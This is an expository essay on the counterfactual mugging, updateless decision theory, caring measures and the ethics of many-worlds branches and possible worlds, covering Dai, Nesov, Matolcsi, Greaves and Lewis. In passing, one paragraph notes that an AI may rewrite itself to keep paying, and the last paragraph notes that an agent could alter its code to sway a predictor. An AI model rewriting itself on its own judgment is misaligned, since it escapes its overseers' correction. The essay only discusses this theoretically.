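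In Dai's first version, the agent waited for an input and then looked for the best response to that input alone. Dai later changed this because it can fail when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose two copies of a person wake up in rooms 1 and 2, and each has to choose A or B without talking to the other. They win a prize only if they choose differently. The copy in room 1 can't tell whether choosing A would win, because that depends on the copy in room 2, which faces the same problem. Choosing a whole policy, which specifies a choice for each room, solves this. "A in room 1, B in room 2" wins, and so does the reverse. Both copies run the same procedure and break the tie in the same way, so they pick the same policy and each makes the choice it specifies for their room.

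The sum in step 3 assumes that what an agent wants in one world doesn't depend on what happens in another. Dai allowed an agent to have preferences about all the worlds taken together, and noted that separate weights are enough only if this assumption holds. Someone who wants a disease cured in at least one world, and doesn't mind which, will care less about a cure on heads if there is already one on tails. No set of fixed weights can represent that preference. Discussions of the mugging nearly always assume that dollars in different worlds add up.

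### Knowing the result and paying anyway

This view can sound like pretending not to know how the coin landed. The LessWrong contributor cousin_it (2010) encouraged that impression in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, writing that a person who might be any of several copies can act as though they were all of them until they learn which one they are. When a reader asked for more detail about the mugging, cousin_it replied that an updateless agent doesn't even notice that it is in the tails world. It sees two universes whose weights have never changed, sees that its decision has consequences in both, and picks the option with the better total. This confused the reader, because the person in the mugging has learned which world they are in.

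The agent can still respond to what it observes. It has to notice Omega's request to find the right line in its table. If someone asks it how the coin landed and it cares about giving true answers, the best policy is to say "tails" after seeing tails, since this gives a true answer in the tails world and changes nothing in the heads world. It would also bet on tails at any odds if the bet had no effect on the heads world. By every ordinary test, the agent believes that the coin fell tails. Heads still has a weight of one half, but this shows only in decisions that affect the heads world, and that weight can't be a belief about how the coin landed.

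### Weights as degrees of concern

Dai suggests that the weights form a caring measure. On the other three readings in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai finds it hard to see how anyone could justify particular weights before having any evidence.

If only one world is real, we would need to know something about how it came to be the real one in order to set the weights, and we know nothing about that. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would also have been very lucky that the real one has anybody in it. If all the worlds are real and the weights are beliefs about our location, we have no reason to favour any location before looking around. But with infinitely many worlds the weights can't all be equal, because they could not add up to 1. If some worlds are more real than others, we don't know what makes them so. Evolution may have given us sensible expectations, but Dai replies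 that this only moves the question back to the starting point that evolution worked from.

The caring measure is just as arbitrary, but people are allowed arbitrary values. One commenter objected that this concedes far too much. If weights reflect how much someone cares about each world, the commenter wrote, a creationist and a rational atheist differ only in taste. The commenter also asked why, if no fact settles which weights are right, people shouldn't choose a "wishful thinking" prior, on which everything turns out the way they would like.

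Dai replied that thinking something does not make it so. In Dai's view, people choose the first weights through moral philosophy instead, and everything after that follows as strictly as before. Dai also asked whether the commenter, given a watertight proof that all possible worlds are real, would put all their money into lottery tickets for the sake of the worlds in which they win. If they would carry on much as before, they probably already care more about simple, orderly worlds. The commenter called this a good point and promised to think about it.

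The reply works against someone who claims to have no preference between orderly worlds and lucky ones, but not against someone who really would buy the tickets. We can tell this person that their expectations are badly wrong if weights are beliefs, but only that they care about strange things if weights are concern. Losing the ability to call them mistaken is a smaller loss than it looks, because ordinary Bayesians also start from priors that no evidence supports, and two of them with sufficiently different priors can see all the same evidence and still disagree.

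A more important gap for the mugging is that a caring measure doesn't have to stay fixed. A person might care equally about the heads and tails worlds until the coin lands, and afterwards care only about the world they are in. If values can be arbitrary, there seems to be no reason to rule this out. To get from "weights express concern" to "pay Omega", we need a reason why concern should not change with the evidence.

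One possible reason to keep the original weights is stability. An agent that expects to care less about other worlds once it learns which one it is in has a motive to change itself beforehand so that it will still pay. LessWrong's entry on updateless decision theory presents this as a problem for AI safety, because an AI may act on the motive and rewrite itself, which is risky. Fixed weights remove the motive. But this argument gives a reason only to someone who has not yet seen how the coin landed. A person who first hears of the arrangement after tails has no earlier wish to protect or commitment to honour.

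### Deciding without probabilities

David Matolcsi reached a similar position in a sequence of three posts in 2026, through a puzzle about what probabilities are. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, a friend says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. The friend seems mistaken, and not just expressing a taste, but it is hard to say what is wrong with the number. Giving simpler hypotheses more weight doesn't settle the question, because simplicity depends on the language we use to state the hypotheses, and in some contrived language "Bigfoot is next door" is very short.

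Matolcsi then tries defining a person's probability for an event as the odds at which they would be equally happy to take either side of a bet on it. This definition works well enough for rain but less well for Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, and a drug makes her forget each waking. The puzzle is how likely she should think heads is when she wakes.

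If she bets money at every waking, she breaks even by winning $2 on heads and losing $1 on tails, because on tails she loses twice. Those odds correspond to a probability of 1/3. Now let the prize be a piece of chocolate. At each waking she chooses between getting it if the coin fell heads and getting it if a random number generator, run afresh each time, succeeds with probability *p*. If two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, she is indifferent when *p* is 1/3, as before. But suppose that repeating an experience she will forget adds nothing:

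- Chocolate on heads: ½ × 1 = ½
- Chocolate from the generator: ½ × *p* + ½ × (1 − (1 − *p*)²)

The last term is there because on tails she gets two tries and needs only one success. The two options are equally good when *p*² − 3*p* + 1 = 0, which makes *p* about 0.382. So her "probability" of heads depends on what she thinks a repeated pleasure is worth.

Matolcsi concludes that probabilities are a handy abstraction for questions about rain or inflation, but stops using them for questions about copies, simulations and miracles. For those, Matolcsi asks only which act leads to a better world. Even the choice to carry an umbrella can be described this way. Carrying one helps the versions of oneself in worlds where it rains and burdens those in worlds where it stays dry, and one has to decide how much each group counts.

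The last post, Matolcsi (2026), *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, proposes a framework for deciding this, called Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care. A person has several ways of spreading concern over worlds and over the moments within them, and gives each way a maximum share of the total. If one way has a 2% share and space turns out to contain a hundred times more stars than expected, that way still counts for 2%. The person then rates an act by its effects in all these worlds, including the effects of similar decisions that others make there.

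On this view, evidence affects what someone should do by showing which worlds their actions can influence. Someone who cares about both worlds with many dragons and worlds with none does best with the policy of getting a sword only if they have seen a lot of dragons. Having seen no dragons, they don't get one. They still care about the dragon worlds as much as before, but going without a sword here makes no difference to how well armed people are there.

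Matolcsi puts rough numbers on this. Suppose that only 0.1% of a person's concern is for worlds valued for their simple physical laws, and nearly all the rest is for worlds that stand out in other ways, such as by being very dramatic. The person is in a world that appears to run on simple laws. They could affect the dramatic worlds only by a roundabout route, such as through a god in a dramatic world who takes an interest in plainer ones. Matolcsi allows 0.1% for such routes, then cuts this to a quarter because they are so contrived, leaving about 0.025%. The simple worlds now have 0.1 out of 0.125, or 80%, of the person's influence, although they began with only 0.1% of the concern. Further adjustments raise this to about 99%, partly because it is so hard to guess what an unknown god would want. Matolcsi admits that the numbers are "kind of made up".

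This answers the wishful thinker better than the lottery tickets did. A person may care mostly about worlds where wishes come true, but if they have watched their own wishes fail, they can do little for those worlds and should try to improve the kind of world they seem to be in.

Omega's request is different, because handing over $100 on tails changes what happens on heads. Matolcsi also thinks a coin toss is too mundane to get its own allocation of care, so heads and tails stay together in the same broad spread of worlds. By that reasoning, the person should pay.

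Matolcsi worries that a framework this flexible lets people adjust the weights until a dilemma comes out the way they wanted. Someone who would rather keep the $100 could say that they never cared much about heads. But if weights are fixed, anyone who gave heads so little weight that refusing was justified would also, before the toss, have given up $10,000 on heads in return for $101 on tails, and hardly anyone would do that with a fair coin.

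### A mugging on both sides of the coin

Two LessWrong contributors independently came up with the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin and asks a person for $100 whichever way it lands. It then pays out $10,000 if it predicts that the person would have paid had the coin landed the other way. In this case, ignoring the other result seems to hurt even someone who cares only about their own world.

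| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An updateless agent pays whether the coin lands heads or tails, and makes $9,900 for certain. Suppose instead that an agent sees heads, drops the tails world, and treats what it would have done on tails as already settled. It refuses to pay, because paying now costs $100 whatever it would have done on tails. It would have reasoned the same way on tails, so it gets nothing however the coin lands. Someone who refuses in Nesov's mugging can at least say that they are better off in the world they are actually in, but this agent can't.

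One contributor could not think of an opposite case, where the agent that ignores the other result is sure to get more. No such case exists as long as the payoff in each world depends only on the agent's policy. A policy that does better than another in every world also has a higher weighted total for any positive weights, so an updateless agent will never choose the worse one.

The case for this view is less clear when other agents are involved. In a later comment on cousin_it's post, Dai imagines a group in which every agent reasons in an updateless way, or something close to it, except for one mutant who follows causal decision theory. Everyone knows that there is a mutant but not who it is. Two members picked at random play an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The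 others cooperate, because their partner probably reasons as they do. The mutant defects and comes out ahead. Dai doesn't think this proves the updateless approach wrong, but finds the result weird and asks how any of us can tell that we are not in the mutant's position.

Critics point out that a person can accept Omega's two-sided offer without caring about the other world. If the coin fell heads, the $10,000 goes to the person in the heads world. If that person would give the same answer on heads and tails, their paying now is evidence that Omega predicted they would pay on tails, so they are spending $100 to end up $9,900 richer. An evidential decision theorist reasons the same way in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Painting one copy's room green and the other's blue would not change their choices, and how the coin fell seems no more relevant than the colour of the room. In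 Nesov's mugging, by contrast, the person who pays gets nothing back.

A defender of the argument suggested breaking the connection by asking for $100 on heads and $200 on tails, so that a person who pays the smaller sum would not automatically pay the larger. This probably isn't enough. Paying on heads is worthwhile for an evidential decision theorist if it raises the probability that they would have paid on tails by more than one percentage point. On tails, the threshold is two points. The connection would be that weak only if the two requests had almost nothing in common.

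Suppose that Omega manages this, perhaps by asking for money on heads and for some unrelated sacrifice on tails. The updating agent now refuses on both sides and is certain to lose out. This counts seriously against the rule of holding fixed everything one knows and weighing only the present act, but it doesn't show that the tails world matters for its own sake. Without the connection, someone who pays on heads is sending money to a counterpart on tails and hoping that the counterpart would do the same for them. Two selfish people in a prisoner's dilemma also do worse than two people who care about each other. This gives each of them a reason to wish they were both less selfish, which MacAskill could accept because he assesses characters separately from acts. But it doesn't show either of them that the other's winnings are valuable.

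### Keeping part of the concern

The views described so far give the heads world either all of its original weight or none. In a LessWrong discussion about worlds where one does not exist as a conscious observer, Dai raised the possibility of a weight in between. Suppose that a person who has seen tails values a dollar on heads at *k* times a dollar in their own world. Then *k* is 0 for someone who has fully updated and 1 for an updateless person facing a fair coin. If paying $100 on tails earns a prize of $X on heads, it is worth paying when *k* × X is more than 100.

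- With a prize of $10,000, the person pays if *k* is above 0.01.
- With a prize of $101, the person pays only if *k* is above 100/101, or about 0.99.

Dai's example was the second of these, with stakes of $101 and $100. Someone who cares half as much about the other world as about their own would pay in Nesov's mugging and refuse in Dai's. By varying the prize, we could in principle measure how much a person still cares about the other world. If they start paying once the prize passes $400, their *k* is a quarter.

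Partial concern fits the intuition that the other world matters somewhat, but it still conflicts with earlier plans. Before the toss, the $101 version is a favourable bet, worth 50 cents on average, so a person with a *k* of one half would have wanted to commit to it. After the toss, they will break with their earlier plan whenever the prize is between $100 and $200, and a person with a *k* of one tenth will do so for any prize between $100 and $1,000.

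People with partial concern for the other world can also lose out for certain. Suppose Omega repeats its two-sided offer, asking for $100 on either result but now paying only $190 to someone who would have paid on the other. A person who pays on both makes $90 however the coin lands. Someone with a *k* of one half who treats the two results as unconnected values the other world's $190 at $95, refuses on either result, and gets nothing. Partial concern prevents this loss only when the prize is large compared with the cost. One of the contributors who found the two-sided case doubted that any intermediate position could survive, and this example is a good reason for the doubt.

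Dai took the middle position seriously because of a problem with selfishness. A selfish person who is about to be copied cares equally about the two people who will wake up, one in a green room and one in a blue room. Once they wake in the green room, they care about themselves and not about the person in the blue room. Finding out where they are has changed what they want, so keeping the weights on worlds fixed is not enough to make them updateless. Their values have to stay fixed too, and it isn't obvious which values those should be.

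Commenting on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Dai repeated three options from an earlier post. We could freeze our selfish values as they are now, so that our experiences stop changing them. We could restore them to what they were before we learned who we are. Or we could keep a decision theory that looks irrational from the updateless point of view, perhaps because we value having it. Dai had not settled on an answer and was willing to consider that updating might be correct for people with selfish values like these.

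This suggests another version of the middle position, which Dai also mentioned, where a person's concern for others is updateless but their concern for themselves depends on what they observe. No single value of *k* describes such a person. They would not give Omega $100 so that their counterpart in the heads world could have a better holiday. But if the $10,000 would have gone to strangers in that world who badly needed it, they would pay as readily as any updateless agent. In Nesov's version the coin is deterministic, so no such strangers exist.

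## The view that other branches count because they exist

Such strangers would exist if Omega used a quantum coin. Suppose it fires a photon at a half-silvered mirror and counts a reflection as heads and a transmission as tails. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, both results occur. The person who learns that it was tails, and has to decide whether to pay the $100, is in one branch. The other branch contains a person with exactly the same past up to the toss, who is about to receive either $10,000 or nothing.

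If both branches exist, an agent who cares impartially about everyone who exists has an ordinary reason to pay, because losing $100 in this branch goes with gaining $10,000 in the other. The agent still has this reason after fully updating on tails, since it learns only which branch it is in. On this view, people in another branch count because they exist, just as people in another country do. If tails is the only outcome that actually happens, the heads world counts for nothing because nobody lives there.

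*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* lists this as one possible motive for paying, though it notes in a footnote that it is debatable whether this is really concern for a counterfactual world. Unlike a commitment, this motive gives even people born into the problem a reason to pay, if they think the other branch is likely enough to exist.

### What the argument needs

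Physicists disagree about whether the heads branch exists. Butterfield, in *The Multiverse*, surveys three kinds of many-world theory and says he cannot believe in quantum branches, though he accepts possible worlds of some sort and is undecided about the bubble universes of cosmology. He thinks defenders of branches must show that even large objects, when perfectly isolated, obey the standard quantum equation. Showing this is hard because a few stray atoms or photons spoil the isolation. Defenders must also refute the rival theories that keep the equation but have only one world.

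The agent can decide whether to pay without knowing whether the heads branch exists. Let *e* be its probability that the branch exists, and let *d* be the amount by which its paying raises the probability that Omega predicted payment there. If the two branches have equal measure, paying is worthwhile when *e* × *d* × $10,000 is more than $100, which means *e* × *d* must be above 1%. If the predictor is nearly perfect, *d* is close to 1, so someone who gives many-worlds a 2% chance should pay.

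This view may not require quantum branches. If space is large enough to contain many regions like ours that differ in small details, then somewhere a person with the same history is dealing with an Omega whose deterministic coin fell heads. Nesov ruled out heads branches of any significant size, but not distant duplicates. Someone who believes the universe is that large could therefore have a reason to pay in the original puzzle too.

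The factor *d* is needed because the other branch's existence alone doesn't make paying worthwhile. The choice made in this branch also has to bear on what Omega does in the other, and the branches cannot affect each other. Butterfield uses the two-slit experiment to explain why. Electrons fired one at a time at a barrier with two slits build up a pattern of bands on a screen behind it, which shows that the two routes interfere. If air molecules bump into the electrons and so register which slit each one used, two humps replace the bands. This process, called decoherence, happens almost everywhere outside a carefully shielded laboratory, so branches with different coin results soon stop influencing each other in any way we could detect.

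Any connection between the branches must therefore depend on something they share. Omega may have studied the person before the photon reached the mirror, or it may work in each branch from facts that were already in place by then. An evidential decision theorist treats paying as evidence about what Omega found, while a functional decision theorist holds that choosing to pay also determines what Omega's model of the person does.

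A strict causal theorist can agree that the heads branch is real and that people there matter as much as people here, and still refuse to pay. Paying would lose $100 in this branch and have no effect in the other. Causal and evidential theorists agree about who counts and disagree only about how to evaluate an act.

Some philosophers think that who counts depends partly on causation. According to Miller (2006), in *Morality in a branching universe*, we owe duties to people only if they exist and are causally connected to us. This explains why we owe nothing to merely possible people, who don't exist, or to the inhabitants of Lewis's possible worlds, who exist but have no causal connection to us.

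Miller applies the test to a model by Storrs McCall in which every physically possible future already exists as a branch, and all but one of them drop away as time passes. People on those future branches pass both parts of the test. On this model, a woman who decides not to conceive a child lets people who already exist vanish, and Miller argues that having children would therefore be a duty.

Miller's test is harder to apply to a quantum branch that split off a minute ago. The branch is connected to ours through a shared past, but nothing we do now can affect it. Her stated reason for the test is that we should consider those whose lives we can causally affect, which suggests that people in the other branch don't count.

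### Selfish people in different branches

The argument for paying assumed an impartial agent. In a case discussed on LessWrong, two copies of a person wake up in separate but identical worlds, each with a button. If copy A presses, A loses $1 and copy B gains $2. If B presses, nothing happens. While neither knows which copy they are, both have reason to press. Then one of them sees a letter A on the wall. Whether that copy should still press depends on whether it cares about B. If both copies want only to increase happiness, they have no conflict, and A still presses. If they are selfish, A keeps the dollar, although both could have agreed earlier to value each other's welfare.

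The same discussion raised a doubt about treating existence as the dividing line. Suppose someone would help a copy in another branch but not a counterpart who, as we ordinarily say, does not exist. If a payment depends on what this counterpart would decide, something presumably has to work out the decision, and it may be as convinced of its own existence as we are of ours. This argument has some force if the predictor runs a detailed simulation, but very little if it relies on a person's past behaviour.

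### Branches ahead and branches behind

Philosophers of physics have worked out in some detail how a person should care about several branches at once. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch’s Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, asks what could replace probability if every outcome of a measurement occurs. Someone facing a measurement can know beforehand that she will have several successors who see different results. She then has nothing left to be uncertain about, but she still has to act, and her choice may help some successors at the expense of others.

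Greaves, like Vaidman, holds that a branching person should care about all her future branches in proportion to their squared amplitudes. The squared amplitudes then form a caring measure that takes the place of probabilities in decision theory, and she can calculate expected value with them as before. Greaves thinks any reason an ordinary person has to care about her one future is equally a reason for a branching person to care about all of hers.

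The exact proportions are harder to explain. David Deutsch and David Wallace tried to derive them from principles of rational choice. One principle is that an agent should be indifferent between two bets with the same rewards on measurements of the same quantity on the same state, even if the measuring devices work differently. Greaves argues that this principle is hard to justify once the agent is certain that every result will occur. She accepts the proportions as a basic rule of rationality and thinks the derivation only illustrates that the rule is coherent.

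A rule for weighting branches is needed for science as well as for action. Many-worlds predicts a branch for every possible run of results, so without such a rule, no experiment could count for or against it.

Wallace (2005) shows how branch weights can come from an agent's preferences. The paper, *Three kinds of branching universe*, is unpublished, and he keeps it online with a warning that he may no longer endorse it. In his example, a universe is about to split into two branches, and a particle will decay in only one of them. The agent can choose to receive $1,000 if it decays or $1,000 if it doesn't. A moment after paying out, the apparatus erases every trace of the decay and of the choice. From then on, the universe is physically the same whichever bet the agent chose, with one successor who has the money and one who doesn't. An agent who cares only about the money later on should therefore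 be indifferent between the bets, which amounts to giving each branch a weight of one half.

This reasoning assumes that one future is better than another if it gives a reward to every successor who would have got it in the other, and to some more. In Adam Elga's counterexample, someone who would slightly rather be a physicist than a musician might still prefer, for variety, to be a physicist in some branches and a musician in others. Wallace does not share the intuition and thinks it matters only in contrived cases. But the example does show that someone can care about existing branches without simply adding up the value of each.

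Greaves and Wallace, like Vaidman, write about branches in the agent's future. But by the time Omega asks for $100, the split has already happened. The person in the heads branch isn't a successor of the person in the tails branch, so Greaves's reason for caring about one's successors doesn't apply. The two are more like children of the same parent. The parent had a reason to provide for both, but it doesn't follow that one child has to provide for the other.

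An impartial agent doesn't need a family tie to other branches to care about them, but it still has to decide how much each one counts. The obvious choice is to weight each branch by its squared amplitude. If gains add up across branches, the squared amplitude of the heads branch serves as the caring weight *c* in the original puzzle, and paying is better when *c* is above about 0.0099. For the photon, *c* is one half, so an impartial believer in many worlds pays exactly when an updateless agent would.

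### Counting branches

Fin Moorhouse's *Ethics in Many Worlds* considers what would follow if we counted branches instead of weighing them. In a simplified model, every world becomes ten worlds each day. Someone can book a five-hour spa visit today or a two-hour visit in ten days. By then there will be ten billion copies of the person, who will enjoy twenty billion hours between them, so the later visit seems far better. By the same reasoning, it would be better to have a dental procedure today, even one that lasted until the evening, than one half as long in ten days.

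Real branching would be much faster than this. The number of branches is so large that it could dominate the choices of even someone who thinks many-worlds is very unlikely. It would also affect Omega's offer. If the winner spent the $10,000 at once but Omega collected the $100 three days later, a thousand people would each lose $100, so someone who counted branches should refuse.

A philosopher of physics whom Moorhouse consulted thought the argument probably depends on being able to count branches. Greaves points out that branches have no definite number on the modern account, in which they emerge through decoherence. If we instead weight them by a measure whose total never changes, a day of branching doesn't change the overall importance of what happens.

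Moorhouse was not fully satisfied, since nobody can feel the measure of their own branch and it isn't obvious why pain should matter less in a small one. Your measure is far smaller today than it was yesterday, but it would be odd to conclude that your welfare now matters far less. A commenter replied that measure is a way of counting experiences, not a feature of any one of them, just as a utilitarian multiplies the value of an experience by the number of people who have it. The photon version of the mugging avoids the comparison with yesterday because it depends only on the ratio between the measures of two branches at the same time.

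### Using the same evidence twice

Believing in many copies also affects how a person should use evidence when making a decision. In another case from LessWrong, a person faces a mathematical question too hard to answer unaided, such as whether any square number leaves a remainder of 139,926 when divided by 314,159. They start out thinking "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Their calculator, which is right 99% of the time and makes its errors at random, displays "yes". They can now take a bet that wins $1 if the answer is yes and loses $1,000 if it is no. This looks like a bad bet, since someone who is 99% confident should risk at most $99 to win $1.

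Suppose that *N* copies of the person, in different branches, face this situation, and that each cares about the total winnings. The mathematical answer is the same in every branch, but the calculator's errors are not. If the answer is yes, 0.99*N* copies see "yes". If it is no, only 0.01*N* do. An evidential decision theorist who has updated on the display, and who knows that everyone who sees "yes" will choose alike, works out the value of betting like this:

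- 0.99 × 0.99*N* × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01*N* × $1,000 = about +$0.88*N*

So they take the bet, and they would take one at any odds up to 9,801 to 1. They have used the display twice, first to raise the probability of yes from 50% to 99%, and again when working out how many copies would win or lose. With the original fifty-fifty, the sum is:

- 0.5 × 0.99*N* × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01*N* × $1,000 = about −$4.5*N*

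Now they refuse, and the break-even odds are 99 to 1, as they should be. If the copies who see "no" get the mirror-image bet and each group makes the same mistake of ignoring the other, 99% of the copies win $1 and 1% lose $1,000, an average loss of about $9 per copy whichever answer is right. The earlier example of a person copied on tails involved similar double counting, but the number of people in that example depended on the coin, while here it is the same under either answer.

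An agent who cares about all its copies should therefore use the evidence only once, by counting who sees it. A commenter observed that in a large and sufficiently random universe, this happens almost automatically. Somebody sees "yes" whichever answer is correct, so the fact that somebody sees it doesn't rule out either answer. In a small deterministic universe, the same observation could rule out some possibilities, and the agent would stop caring about them. On the existence view, this is the difference between the photon and Nesov's settled coin.

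In an older calculator puzzle about the copies who see the other answer, a student in an exam has to say whether a number Q, given by a complicated formula, is even. The student uses the same kind of calculator, sees "even", and writes that down. Omega then asks what it should write on the exam paper in the case where the calculator displayed "odd". The student is 99% sure that Q is even, and Q is the same number in both cases, so "even" seems right, but a student who saw "odd" would want to write "odd".

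If the errors are quantum events, those other exam papers exist, and an impartial student wants as many of them as possible to be correct. Suppose Omega asks everyone who sees "even" and nobody who sees "odd". A student who updates on seeing "even" and then counts papers finds that the two answers tie, because there is a 99% chance that Q is even and the choice affects 1% of the papers, and a 1% chance that Q is odd and it affects 99%. A student who counts papers but keeps the original fifty-fifty odds prefers "odd" by 99 to 1.

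| Method | Highest odds for a bet on one's own display | What to write where the display was "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| Update, ignore other copies | 99 to 1 | "Even", by 99 to 1 |
| Update, then count copies | 9,801 to 1 | A tie |
| Count copies from the original odds | 99 to 1 | "Odd", by 99 to 1 |

Only the method in the bottom row gives sensible answers in both columns. The exam result, however, depends on how Omega chooses whom to ask. The tie would be correct if Omega picked one student at random and would have asked the matching question had that student seen "odd". In that case, the fact that the chosen student saw "even" would be further evidence about Q.

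### If every possible world exists

If existing is enough for a world to deserve concern, people who believe in more worlds have more to care about. David Lewis is the extreme case, because he believed that every possible world exists. *The Multiverse* explains that he thought no world is special except to the people in it, and that "actual" works like "here", referring to whichever world the speaker is in.

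Adams (1974), in *Theories of Actuality*, objected that this would take away our reason to avoid doing harm. If an evil that I refrain from doing will happen in some other world anyway, it is hard to see what is wrong with doing it in this one. The total amount of good and evil across all the worlds stays the same whatever I do. Adams thought that our strong disapproval of people who cause evils reflects a belief that the actual world is special absolutely, not just to us.

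Lewis answered in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), and Cresswell discusses the reply in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can* (2005). Lewis agreed that it is futile to want the whole system of worlds to be better, since it could not have been different. But he thought the wants in question are about ourselves, and he wrote of the evils in other worlds, "They aren't your evils." People who buy lottery tickets know somebody will win, and want it to be them. In the same way, a decent person wants not to be someone who does evil.

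Lewis thought the objection was a problem only for especially pure utilitarians, who want to maximise the total good wherever it occurs. This did not bother him, and in *Reply to McMichael* he calls it a "strange doctrine" that nothing matters except the total balance of good and evil.

Lewis's reply does little to help someone who wants to pay Omega because the heads branch exists. Their reason for paying was an impartial concern for people wherever they are. If they need not worry about evils in other worlds, they also need not worry about whether a stranger in one of those worlds receives $10,000.

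Cresswell finds the reply oddly self-centred and proposes another. On a standard account of obligation, I ought to do something if some world open to me where I do it is better than any where I don't. This test compares worlds rather than adding them up, so its verdicts are the same whether or not the other worlds are real. According to Cresswell, when a follower of Lewis says that my counterpart in another world saves a drowning child, this means only that I could have saved the child, which is why I am to blame if I didn't.

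Mark Heller pressed Adams's objection in 2003 with a more elaborate story. Roz, on Earth, sees a child drowning, and Lisa, on a distant planet, sees another. Each is the only person who can help. Each woman's decision works through an electron in her brain, and a law of nature requires the two electrons to spin in opposite directions. If Roz decides to save the child she sees, Lisa decides not to save the other, and vice versa, so one child lives and one dies whatever Roz does. Heller thinks Roz may then have no clear duty to save the child in front of her. He thinks Lewis's worlds would put all of us in her position, and since we plainly do have such duties, he rejects those worlds.

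Cresswell accepts nearly everything Heller says about Roz and Lisa, but objects that Heller has described distant parts of one world rather than other possible worlds.

### Whether the replies carry over to quantum branches

Quantum branches resemble Heller's distant planet more than Lewis's worlds. Lewis held that two things belong to the same world if they are related in space or time. Butterfield quotes a passage in which Lewis suggests that our own world might have many world-like parts, and that a special telescope might show us one where somebody very like Napoleon conquers everything. Branches that share a past would be parts of one world in Lewis's sense. Cresswell's defence of Lewis therefore doesn't apply to them, and it is harder to dismiss the suffering in them as not ours, since most people would think that suffering on another planet mattered.

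Heller's conclusion does not carry over either. Roz loses her reason to act because Lisa is certain to do the opposite, but people in different branches who share a past tend to do the same thing. If Roz is someone who rows out when she sees a child drowning, she does so in nearly all the branches where she sees one, as weighed by measure. If she is someone who walks on, hardly any of those children survive. Her choice is therefore strong evidence about how many are saved, and paying Omega on tails is evidence of the same kind about what happens on heads. (Moorhouse also mentions the idea that choosing wisely here might make another self choose unwisely, and sets it aside as muddled.)

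The correlation no longer holds if Roz bases her decision on a photon measurement. The child then drowns in half of the branches, by measure, whatever result she sees, and she would have done better to row straight out.

Adams's objection also applies to Dai's caring measure, which treats all possible worlds as real. Dai can reply, as Lewis did not, that the agent's decision procedure gives the same output for the same input in every world where it runs. The total value of all the worlds could not have been different, but it still depends on that output, which the agent doesn't know until it has decided. Causal theorists will find this reply no more convincing than the photon example.

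In *The Nature of Contingency* (2020), as Butterfield describes it, Alastair Wilson proposes that possible worlds are branches of the quantum universe, which would remove the difference between Lewis's worlds and quantum branches. If I might have been in Rome last August, that is because someone suitably like me was in Rome then in another branch. On this proposal, whatever could have happened does happen in some branch, so a coin that landed tails in every branch could not have landed heads. People who care about what exists and people who care about what was possible will therefore care about the same things.

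Butterfield admires the boldness of Wilson's proposal but rejects it. He objects that this account of possibility would fail if physicists replaced quantum theory with a theory that has no branches. He also objects that the proposal makes too much necessary. The quantum state of the universe determines which branches exist, so if the branches are all the possibilities, the state itself could not have been different.

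This brings back Adams's worry about a fixed total. Wilson could use Cresswell's reply and say that a child being saved in another branch means only that Roz could have saved the child here. But then the $10,000 in the heads branch is only money that someone could have had, and the branch's existence no longer adds to the case for paying Omega.

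## Whether concern extends to worlds that logic rules out

Every world discussed so far has been consistent. A coin that fell tails could have fallen heads without contradiction, and Lewis would have said that in some real world it did. Now suppose Omega uses a digit of pi instead of the coin. The digit is the same in every quantum branch, in every distant region of space and in all of Lewis's worlds. If the other outcome still deserves weight, then so does an impossible world, one that looks consistent only to someone who hasn't done the calculation.

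Nesov introduced this version in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009). Omega announces that it has worked out the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8. Because the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000, but only to someone who would hand over the $100 on an even digit. For a person who can't calculate the digit and thinks odd and even equally likely, agreeing to this in advance is worth $4,950, as with the coin.

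Nesov wanted to undermine the intuition that a coin could land either way but a mathematical truth could not be otherwise. On this view the two muggings are essentially the same, so an agent that pays in one should pay in the other. Nesov was less sure about human beings, who may stop valuing the alternative once they learn the fact, and admitted changing position on this more than once.

### Supposing that the digit is different

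If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the person would have done had it been even, and it isn't clear that this question has an answer. On the standard account, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the possible worlds most like ours where A is true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) explains, this makes the conditional automatically true whenever A is impossible, because there are no such worlds. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, mathematicians would have been amazed" is true, but so is "if Hobbes had squared the circle, mathematicians would not have been amazed". Omega could not use this account, because it would be true both that the person would have paid and that they would have refused.

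Nesov proposed treating the supposition as a change to the agent's code. The 10,001st digit is 5, which is odd, so Omega is deciding whether to award the prize. Suppose the agent's program computes the digit and hands over $100 only if it is odd, which is the case where nobody will ask for the money. If Omega ran this program unchanged, it would see the agent pay. Instead, Omega replaces the test for oddness with the answer "no" and runs the rest. The altered program keeps its $100, so the agent gets no prize. This involves no contradiction, because the altered program is ordinary code that differs from the original. Nesov thinks we do the same with a coin when we imagine an agent that saw tails instead of heads.

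A coin's result enters the program at one identifiable place, while a fact about pi may be implicit in code with no explicit reference to pi. Nesov answered that the meaning of the question determines the right place to cut.

Dai objected with a more obvious fact, asking whether you would pay Omega because 0 is even if it promised a reward in the case where 0 was odd. Dai concluded that there is no objective answer to what someone would do if 1 were even, and that Omega's answer would depend on the details of its program. An agent that knew those details could rewrite itself so that Omega reached the profitable answer. So if we include problems like this one, every decision procedure will sometimes give an agent a reason to replace it.

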